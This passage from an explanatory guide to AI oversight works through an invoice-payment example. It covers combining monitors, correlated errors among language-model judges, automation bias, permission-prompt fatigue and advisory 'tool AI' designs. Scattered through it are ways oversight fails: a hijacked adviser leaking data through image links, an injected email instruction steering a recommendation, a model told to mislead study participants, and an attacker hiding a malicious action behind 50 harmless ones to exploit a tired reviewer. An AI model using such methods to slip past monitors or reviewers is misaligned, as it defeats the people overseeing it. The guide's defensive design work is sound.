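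The company could raise an *alarm if any monitor flags* the payment. A harmful payment then gets through only when both monitors miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so the detection rate is 99%. However, a harmless payment stays out of the clerk's queue only if neither monitor flags it, which happens 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the time. The false-alarm rate is therefore 1.99%, or about 199 false alarms a day. At five minutes per alarm, true or false, the clerk would need more than 17 hours a day. A company that requires several verifiers to approve every payment also uses this rule, because one refusal stops the payment.

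The company could instead raise an *alarm only if all monitors flag* the payment. The detection rate falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%, or one false alarm a day. It now misses about two harmful payments a day instead of one, but the clerk has only nine alarms to read.

A compromise is an *alarm if at least k of n monitors flag* the payment. If each monitor flags a certain kind of payment with probability *p*, the chance of an alarm is

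P(alarm) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* monitors out of *n*. With two monitors, *k* = 1 is the "any" rule and *k* = 2 is the "all" rule, so the company needs a third monitor to get anything new. If the third is as good as the others, a two-of-three rule detects 97.2% of harmful payments and flags about 0.03% of harmless ones.

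| Rule, with independent errors | Harmful payments caught a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| Any of two | 9.9 | 199 | 5% |
| Both of two | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Two of three | 9.7 | 3 | 77% |

If the monitors are independent, a rule that raises an alarm when at least two of three flag something catches more than a single monitor and raises far fewer false alarms. Most of that advantage comes from the assumption of independence.

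In a *cascade*, a monitor that needs little compute checks everything, and a more compute-intensive verifier checks only what the monitor flags. The clerk gets an alarm only if both flag the same item. A cascade has the same error rates as the "all" rule but uses much less compute. With the two monitors above, the second would check about 109 payments a day instead of 10,000.

A cascade usually works better with a looser first stage, one that flags more payments, because the verifier checks only what the first stage flags. Suppose ordinary code flags 98% of harmful payments and 10% of harmless ones. It sends about 1,009 payments a day to a language-model verifier, which has the usual 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate. Each day, the cascade catches 8.8 harmful payments and raises 10 false alarms. At the average of $0.22 per decision that Jing measured for prompted models, the verifier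 costs about $222 a day, compared with $2,200 if it checked every payment. Anthropic's two-stage classifier for Claude Code has a loose first stage for the same reason.

### What happens when errors are correlated

Let *q* be the share of harmful payments that each monitor misses, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means the misses are independent, and 1 means both monitors always miss the same payments. Then

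P(both miss) = *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the chance that two independent monitors both miss a payment, and the second is the extra chance due to correlation. The formula for false alarms has the same form, with the false-alarm rate *f* in place of *q*. The two correlations can differ, since monitors might miss the same forgeries but raise false alarms about different suppliers.

If *ρ* is 0.5 for both kinds of error, the chance that both monitors miss a harmful payment is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, so the "any" rule detects 94.5% instead of 99%. The chance that both flag a harmless payment is 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.505%, so the "all" rule raises about 50 false alarms a day instead of one.

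| Rule and measure | Independent errors | *ρ* = 0.5 | Correlation unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any", detection rate | 99% | 94.5% | 90% to 100% |
| "Any", false alarms a day | 199 | 149 | 100 to 200 |
| "All", detection rate | 81% | 85.5% | 80% to 90% |
| "All", false alarms a day | 1 | 50 | 0 to 100 |

Correlation makes each rule worse at preventing the kind of error the company chose it to prevent, and slightly better at preventing the other kind. The "all" rule suffers most, and only about one in seven of its alarms is now real. Two independent monitors would both flag a harmless payment only once in 10,000 cases, so even a little correlation raises that rate many times over. At *ρ* = 0.1, the company would already get 11 false alarms a day.

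The last column of the table holds whatever the correlation is. If the two miss rates are *q*₁ and *q*₂, then

max(0, *q*₁ + *q*₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(*q*₁, *q*₂).

The "any" rule therefore detects at least as much as the better of the two monitors, and the "all" rule raises no more false alarms than the monitor that raises fewer. By the same reasoning, the cascade with the loose first stage will catch between 8.8 and 9 harmful payments a day but could raise anywhere from 0 to 100 false alarms.

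With three or more monitors, the correlation between every pair is not enough to predict how often a majority vote will miss a harmful payment. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10% of harmful payments and each pair misses 5% together, a correlation of about 0.44. If all three monitors miss the same 5%, the majority vote misses 5%. If each shared miss involves only two monitors, the vote misses 15%, and the company would do better with a single monitor, which misses 10%.

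Real panels can show something similar. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied language models that judge which of two responses is better. When they planted errors in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall even as the majority's decisions became less reliable. They recommend using a small set of cases with known answers to choose a voting rule.

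### Why adding monitors helps less and less

Adding more monitors is a poor way for the company to make up for correlation, as Han (2026) explains in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. Han uses "cascade" to mean a series of verifiers that must all accept an answer, which is the "alarm if any flags" rule, not the two-stage arrangement above.

In Han's model, each wrong answer has its own probability of fooling a verifier. The first verifier removes mostly the obvious errors, so each later verifier faces a harder set than the one before. For two verifiers, the model gives the same formula for P(both miss) as above. In Han's example, half the answers are right, each verifier accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones, and the correlation is 0.3.

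| Verifiers | Wrong share of accepted answers, if independent | Wrong share with correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

With ten verifiers, a designer who assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 3,000. For invoice monitors with a 10% miss rate, a correlation of 0.5 and the "any" rule, the same model gives a combined miss rate of 2.4% with five monitors, compared with 0.001% if they were independent, and 1.3% with ten. The five monitors would also raise about 226 false alarms a day.

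If some errors fool every verifier, adding more verifiers cannot raise the detection rate above a fixed limit. For example, if one forged invoice in 20 looks genuine to every monitor the company could add, the detection rate cannot exceed 95%. Han also shows that extra verifiers can eventually do harm if they sometimes reject right answers, because they may reject all the right answers before they reject the most deceptive wrong ones. These results come from mathematics and simulated data, so they show what correlated errors can do, but not how correlated the errors of real verifiers are.

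A common way to summarise the loss is the *effective number of votes*,

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If *n* errors each have variance *σ*² and every pair has correlation *ρ*, their average has variance *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent errors has variance *σ*²/*m*, and *n*_eff is the value of *m* that makes the two variances equal. Two monitors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 1.82. *n*_eff never exceeds 1/*ρ*, which is 2 here, however many monitors the company adds.

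The formula assumes that all errors have the same variance and that every pair has the same correlation. It also uses the average correlation to represent the whole pattern of errors, which is risky, as the example with three monitors shows. Hossain and colleagues warn that *n*_eff does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. It is best used as a warning against giving agreement too much weight.

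### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In *N*-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. Swedish railways used a similar method, with two programs, to control traffic around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

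The method relies on separately written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million random test cases.

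Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, succeeded on more than 99.9% of tests. But the programs failed on the same tests far more often than chance would explain, and on some tests eight failed together. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, quotes the study's conclusion that the hypothesis that the programs failed independently can be rejected at the 99% confidence level.

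Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately would have trouble with the same difficult parts of a problem, such as boundary conditions. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Supporters of *N*-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software must almost never fail, experiments cannot establish that separate versions fail independently.

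### How often language models err together

The largest study of shared errors in language models is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, 71 models on another 14,042, and 20 models on 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. Among the 71 models, when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among the 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

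More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers. Having the same developer raised agreement by only 2.2 percentage points in the set of 71 models and 6.6 in the set of 349. These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they are not values of *ρ*. Two monitors that answer only "flag" or "don't flag" always give the same answer when both are wrong, so the important question for monitors is whether they fail on the same cases.

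When models share errors, a majority vote can do worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

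Manrique and colleagues attribute the majority vote's lower score to correlated errors, but weak members probably also contributed. The 15 models averaged about 0.75, and the two weakest scored below 0.6, so the vote did much better than a typical member. They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, as if the group collectively knew the answers. This is weak evidence of that, because 15 independent random guesses would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of such questions.

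*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured whether models fail on the same cases. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

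The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. A second method, which does not assume that every pair of models is equally correlated, gave almost the same number. The panel scored 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets of language questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the human annotators often disagreed too. But Kohli found that shared difficulty, measured by this disagreement, explained only a small part of the gap.

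More capable models still make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Their average accuracy was 92%, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models.

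Using one model repeatedly is usually worse still. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) draws on 2.5 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. A model's repeated answers to a question scatter around its own typical answer, which is often far from the truth. Averaging removes the scatter but doesn't bring the typical answer closer to the truth, so a team of 30 copies reduced the error of a single copy by a median of only 1.7%. Debate made the copies agree much more closely but didn't reduce the error they shared.

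A single verifier can also repeat its mistake across similar cases. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) examined automatic checkers that marked eight answers to the same mathematics problem. Errors clustered when the answers contained fractions or square roots, for example, although the difficulty of the problems may explain some of the clustering. So if the invoice company's monitor misses one forgery, it will probably miss others made from the same template.

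| What the study combined | Mean error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič: 30 answers from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
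| Xin: eight answers marked by one verifier | 0.53 | 1.7 |

These numbers depend on the test cases as well as the models. A test that mixes very easy and very hard questions will produce a high correlation because all the models fail on the hard ones. The company therefore has to measure how often its own monitors miss the same payments, rather than copy a value of *ρ* from the table.

### Theoria and verifiers built differently

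Some evidence suggests the opposite. In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) compared three verifiers on 185 expert-level problems. Their own system, Theoria, rewrites a solution as small steps. Each step needs a stated justification, such as a citation or a calculation, and separate model calls check whether the justification covers everything that changed. The other two verifiers, based on Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex, read the whole solution and gave it a single confidence score. The researchers set the thresholds so that each verifier accepted 105 answers.

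The three were about equally accurate, but they often accepted different wrong answers. At least one verifier accepted a wrong answer on 15 problems, and all three did so on only two of them. Saldivar and Slivinski also calculated what results they would have got by combining the verdicts.

| Rule | Answers accepted | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier alone | 105 | 7 to 9 |
| Alarm if any of the three objects | 67 | 2 |
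| Alarm if at least two object | 109 | 7 |
| Alarm only if all three object | 140 | 15 |

The "any" rule let through the fewest wrong answers but held back many right ones. The two-of-three rule accepted slightly more answers than a single verifier did, with about as many errors.

However, the 15 problems cannot show much about independence. The solver gave 30 wrong answers. If each verifier's errors had fallen at random among these, any two verifiers would have shared about two. Theoria and the Opus judge shared two, but Theoria and the Codex judge shared four, as many as the two whole-solution judges shared with each other. Theoria's different method may have reduced its overlap with the Opus judge and not with the Codex judge, but a difference of one or two problems would change that interpretation.

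A larger test ran both methods on GPT-5.5, using 95 proofs with one planted error each. Checking step by step caught 90 of the errors, while reading the whole proof caught 79. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where the step-by-step method caught 29 of 32 and the other caught 20. The whole-proof judge caught only one error that the step-by-step judge missed, so combining them under the "any" rule would have caught 91. Both methods missed the remaining four, whereas only about one shared miss would be expected if the methods were independent. A company with only a whole-proof judge would therefore gain a great deal by adding the step-by-step one, but almost nothing would be gained by adding a whole-proof judge to a step-by-step one.

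### How to get real diversity

The studies suggest that adding a second model from a different developer, the easiest way to add variety, does little by itself. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested this on a task close to monitoring, modelled on a common safety arrangement in which weaker but trusted models check the work of a stronger one. Jha used 24 open models from nine lineages (families that share their original training) to look for deliberate backdoors in 1,375 short programs. With skill held equal, pairs from different lineages detected no more backdoors than pairs from the same lineage.

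Jha's results also show why disagreement is a poor basis for choosing monitors. Good monitors agree partly because they find the same real backdoors. Weak ones disagree because each makes its own random mistakes, so a designer who picks the monitors that disagree most may end up with the worst ones. Combining monitors helped less as their skill increased, and no method of choosing a panel by the correlations between its monitors did better than using the best monitor alone.

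Weak monitors can be worth combining. Jha describes an earlier study by Koran and colleagues, who built 12 monitors from one small model by varying its prompts and training. Of their varied panels of five monitors, 94.6% beat a single call to the larger GPT-4.1 at about the same cost. The panels did not consistently beat the much stronger GPT-5.1. So the company should compare the cost of a second monitor with the cost of a better first one.

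A strong reason to use different models for the proposer and its verifier is that a model often misses errors it would make itself. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrates less accurate models, especially those from its own developer, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. Han cites Tsui's finding that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, though they caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

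Using a different method seems to help more, as the planted errors in the Theoria study show, provided the new method can find something the old one cannot. Changing only the prompt may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues found that judges with different prompt styles made errors just as correlated as judges with the same style. Mixing strong and weak models reduced the correlation, to 0.07 between a leading model and a small one, and adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes. But more independent votes don't help if too many of them are wrong, and the mixed panel was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different developers.

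*Different evidence* has the strongest argument behind it but has been tested the least. None of these studies varied the evidence while keeping the models the same. But the Colombian benchmark shows that models can fail together when they all lack the same document. Two of its ten hardest questions depended on a government resolution that the models hadn't been given, and another depended on a court ruling too recent for their training. On each of these three questions, at most one of the 15 models was right, and adding more models with the same information would hardly have helped.

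The invoice company has the same weakness if all its monitors read the same form. A forged invoice for goods that never arrived can match the purchase order in every field. If 2 of the day's 10 harmful payments are like this, monitors that read only the form and the payment history will catch at most 8, except by chance. A few lines of code that check the warehouse's delivery records for a matching entry could catch the other 2. This verifier should be a separate component with access only to those records and the proposal.

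The new verifier would also raise false alarms, because warehouse staff sometimes record a delivery late. If that affected 5% of honest invoices, the "any" rule would add about 500 alarms a day, far more than the clerk could read. The company could instead have the gate hold these payments for a day or two and alert the clerk only if the delivery record is still missing.

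## Using agents that advise but do not act

When the invoice company's monitor raises an alarm, an advisory agent can recommend whether to pay, but the clerk decides. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) puts such systems at Level 0, the lowest of four levels of autonomy, described as "recommendations only, with no autonomous action".

Suppose supplier 4471 sends a second bill for 1,250 euros in the same week, and the monitor flags it. The adviser reads both emails and the purchase order, finds that the two bills cite the same delivery, and recommends refusing the second. The clerk then presses "pay" or "refuse", and the recommendation has no effect if the clerk ignores it.

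A coding agent that asks its user for permission is slightly different, because it carries out the action itself once the user agrees. But the user, like the clerk, has to judge what the agent proposes, so studies of permission requests also show how well people do this.

### Three premises behind the safety claim

Advisory agents are supposed to be safe because a person decides whether to act on their advice, so an agent that is wrong or hijacked does no harm. This is true only if the agent has no direct effects and the person is able to judge the advice and actually does so.

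Permissions can secure most of the first premise, but a recommendation can carry an attack. If the clerk's screen loads images automatically, a hijacked adviser could leak a purchase order's prices by writing them into an image's address. The screen should therefore show recommendations as plain text, without links. If another agent reads the advice instead of the clerk, the advice needs fields as narrow as those on the reader's form.

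The second premise fails when the person lacks the necessary information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action shown to the reviewer may not contain this information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Similarly, the adviser can accurately summarize a forged invoice for the clerk without mentioning that the goods never arrived.

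### How often people follow wrong advice

Most of the research concerns the third premise. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, as when the clerk pays a forgery because the adviser recommended it. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem that the machine did not flag. Most of the experiments below measure errors of commission.

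*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In the first, 123 students answered 30 difficult two-choice questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. On the first four, the model argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation, yet in the group where the model had been wrong all four times, 61% still switched to its answer on the fifth question. Students had little confidence in their original answers to that question, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

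Feedback made a large difference. Overall, people who learned the correct answers followed helpful models 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. The 21% is probably so far below 61% because two of the later experiments ended on a question that people felt sure about. Without feedback, people followed the wrong models 48% of the time and the helpful ones 38%. The clerk's situation is closer to the one without feedback, because a forgery may come to light months after the payment, or never. The students were also poor at telling why an adviser was wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely, although the researchers had told the model to mislead them.

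Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with correct recommendations, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. No group worked without recommendations, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

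Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

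Other studies have found weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led pathology experts to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and correct advice led them to correct a wrong one in only 29. The 7% understates how readily they followed wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include cases in which the advice was right. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both US military academy cadets and the general public rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. At the invoice company, rejecting correct advice would leave honest suppliers unpaid.

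People's stake in the task seems to explain some of the disagreement between studies of automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, while all four others used experts on work like their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. A company therefore encourages approval if its clerks must write an explanation to refuse a payment but can approve one with a single click.

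An experienced clerk would therefore probably do better than the students. But these experiments involved short sessions, and the clerk has to judge advice every day.

### What users do with permission requests

In an early description of auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, it put the figure at 97%. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high rate alone does not prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they object when a request gives them something to consider.

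The study with planted dangerous commands is better evidence of fatigue. Early in a session, the paid testers blocked about 17% of them, but after 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%. Many users also stop answering the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow shell commands, often one broad enough to let nearly any command run, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with its own classifier, so it had a reason to stress them, but other sources are consistent with them. In 80 of the 290 reports about files, users had approved everything in advance.

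*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three ways of asking for permission with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| Who decides | Mean requests shown | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when shown |
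|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model first, then the person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The person's own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People in the third group could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions to themselves, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Showing people fewer requests did not make them stricter. However, people sometimes want an action they didn't request. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them may have liked the idea. Yan also recruited some people for the third group alone, so people were not assigned to the groups entirely at random.

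*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep working, rather than from growing trust. A system that learned from such approvals in order to ask people less often would treat them as lasting permission, even if the user had only been tired.

### When a recommendation becomes a decision

A clerk who follows 99 of every 100 recommendations might be checking them all and finding one mistake, or might hardly be reading them. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so the company also has to know how often the adviser is wrong.

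Let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong and *r* the share that the clerk rejects. Even if every rejection is justified, the clerk catches only *r*/*w* of the wrong ones. If *r* is 1%, the clerk could be catching every wrong recommendation when *w* is also 1%, but misses at least four in five when *w* is 5%.

In that second case, the adviser makes nearly all the decisions, although it has no permission to approve a payment and the clerk's name is on the approval. An instruction hidden in a supplier's email can then lead to a payment again, because it can change the recommendation.

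The company should therefore set the gate's rules as if the clerk will accept whatever the adviser recommends. If the gate refuses amounts above the purchase order and the payer uses only account numbers from the supplier file, an attacker who hijacks the adviser cannot get 125,000 euros sent to a stranger, even if the clerk is inattentive.

### Tool AI, oracles and the pressure to automate

The proposal to keep AI systems as advisers is older than today's language models. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made it in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which plans and displays a route but does not drive the car. A *tool*, in his sense, calculates which action would best serve some aim and shows the user that action, its likely results and the alternatives.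 An *agent* makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that even very powerful AI could work as a tool, and that the institute had neglected this possibility.

In the same year, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a similar idea in *Thinking Inside the Box*. Their *oracle* is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be dangerous, partly because a very capable one could manipulate the people who read its answers. This objection applies to the second and third premises, and gets stronger as the adviser becomes more capable than the person it advises.

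The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied to the tool proposal in 2016 with *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that competition will favour agents, because a system that waits for a person to approve each action is slower and more expensive than one that acts by itself. He also argues that the ability to act makes a system better at thinking, because it can choose which data to gather, which calculations to run and which outside resources to use. For example, an adviser that can look up a delivery record will give better advice than one that has only the information someone gives it.

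Recent experience supports the economic argument. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several kinds of Claude Code account in August 2026, and reports that business customers who adopted it complete about 25% more code changes, though they may differ from other customers in other ways. But auto mode replaced the human reviewer with a second model that can block actions, so actions are still checked. Drexler's open agency model, which separates planning from action, faces similar pressure to drop human review wherever people have to approve the plans. The invoice company will feel this pressure most on small, routine payments, and can more easily keep the clerk for the few payments that could do serious harm.

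Gwern's second argument doesn't rule out advisory agents either. The company can get some of the benefits of looking things up by giving its adviser more to read, while the payer keeps the bank credential.

### Scientist AI as an adviser and a guardrail

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a new version of the non-agentic adviser in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the probability that each action an agent proposes will cause harm. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the system would block or replace the action.

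In this second use, the Scientist AI still only gives an estimate, but ordinary code uses it to veto actions without asking anyone. For example, the company could refuse every payment with an estimated chance of fraud above 2%. The check would no longer depend on a tired clerk, but someone would still have to define fraud and choose the 2%, and any error in the estimate would affect payments directly.

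Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as resting on affordances (what a system is able to do), goal-directedness and intelligence. The design limits affordances and goal-directedness while allowing intelligence to grow. Taking tools away from an ordinary language model limits only its affordances, so a model with a goal of its own could still pursue that goal through its advice.

The main part of the design is a Predictor, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a formal argument for its safety. The training data separate factual claims from the act of stating them. For instance, "approve this invoice" might enter the data as the fact that a supplier wrote those words, which the Predictor has to explain rather than obey. The training objective rewards accurate probabilities. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely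 to produce a Predictor that does more than a specified amount of harm when deployed with the guardrail. The reasoning is that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training does not directly encourage such a pattern.

The proof depends on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous Predictors are. It covers goals that arise inside the Predictor, but people could still build the Predictor into an agent. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the non-profit behind the work, calls the framework "a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI". *AI Safety* (2026) is more restrained and treats the Predictor as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

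*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) contains two objections to the guardrail. The first is a mathematical argument that no such filter can reliably block every harmful prompt. The second is a practical objection that if the guardrail has to be as intelligent as the agent it checks, and costs about as much to run, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all. Bengio and colleagues partly anticipated the practical objection, since they offer the guardrail for cases where people deploy powerful agents whether or not it is wise. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the guardrail a way to reduce the damage from agents rather than a replacement for them.

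### Helping the clerk to judge

The adviser should fill in a fixed form rather than hold a conversation. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with a language model were much more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. For the second bill from supplier 4471, the form might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
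| Recommendation | Refuse |
| Reason, from a fixed list | Possible duplicate |
| Evidence for refusing | Both bills cite the same delivery |
| Evidence for paying | The invoice numbers differ |
| Not checked | Whether the warehouse received a second delivery |
| Can the company undo it? | A refusal, yes; a payment, rarely |

The form gives evidence on both sides because the clerk is more likely to agree with a recommendation that comes with only supporting reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes Miller's proposal to go further and present evidence for and against each option without recommending any. It also cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed its sources. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations alone can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared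 with doing the task unaided. Each piece of evidence should therefore have a link that opens the original document from the company's own records.

For a sample of cases, the clerk should record a decision before seeing the advice. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance, and it also helps the company judge how often the advice changes decisions. If the clerk's first decision differs from the advice in 10% of sampled cases, but the clerk rejects only 1% of recommendations in ordinary work, the advice is probably changing many decisions. Someone can then check whether the clerk or the adviser was right. Recording a decision first in every case would use up most of the time the adviser saves.

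The company can also insert recommendations that it knows to be wrong. These should include wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals, and the gate must be ready to stop any planted payment that the clerk approves. The company needs a fair number of these cases, because if the clerk catches 8 out of 10, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Catching 40 out of 50 narrows the range to about 66% to 90%. At one planted case per working day, reaching 50 would take ten weeks. Telling the clerk each result immediately also gives them the feedback that people in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed.

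Warnings from other models may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians consulted ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But models often share mistakes, and a green light on a shared mistake could make the clerk more confident in it.

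Finally, the company should limit how many cases each reviewer gets. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges every case correctly up to a capacity *C* and then tires. The chance of judging case number *ℓ* correctly is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is right half the time on the 50th case and a fifth of the time from the 65th onwards. In Turan's simulation of a coding agent, 57% of dangerous actions got through when this reviewer saw every action, and 42% got through when the reviewer saw only 64% of actions. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones, which gave it a 40% chance of approval under a policy that sent most routine actions for review.

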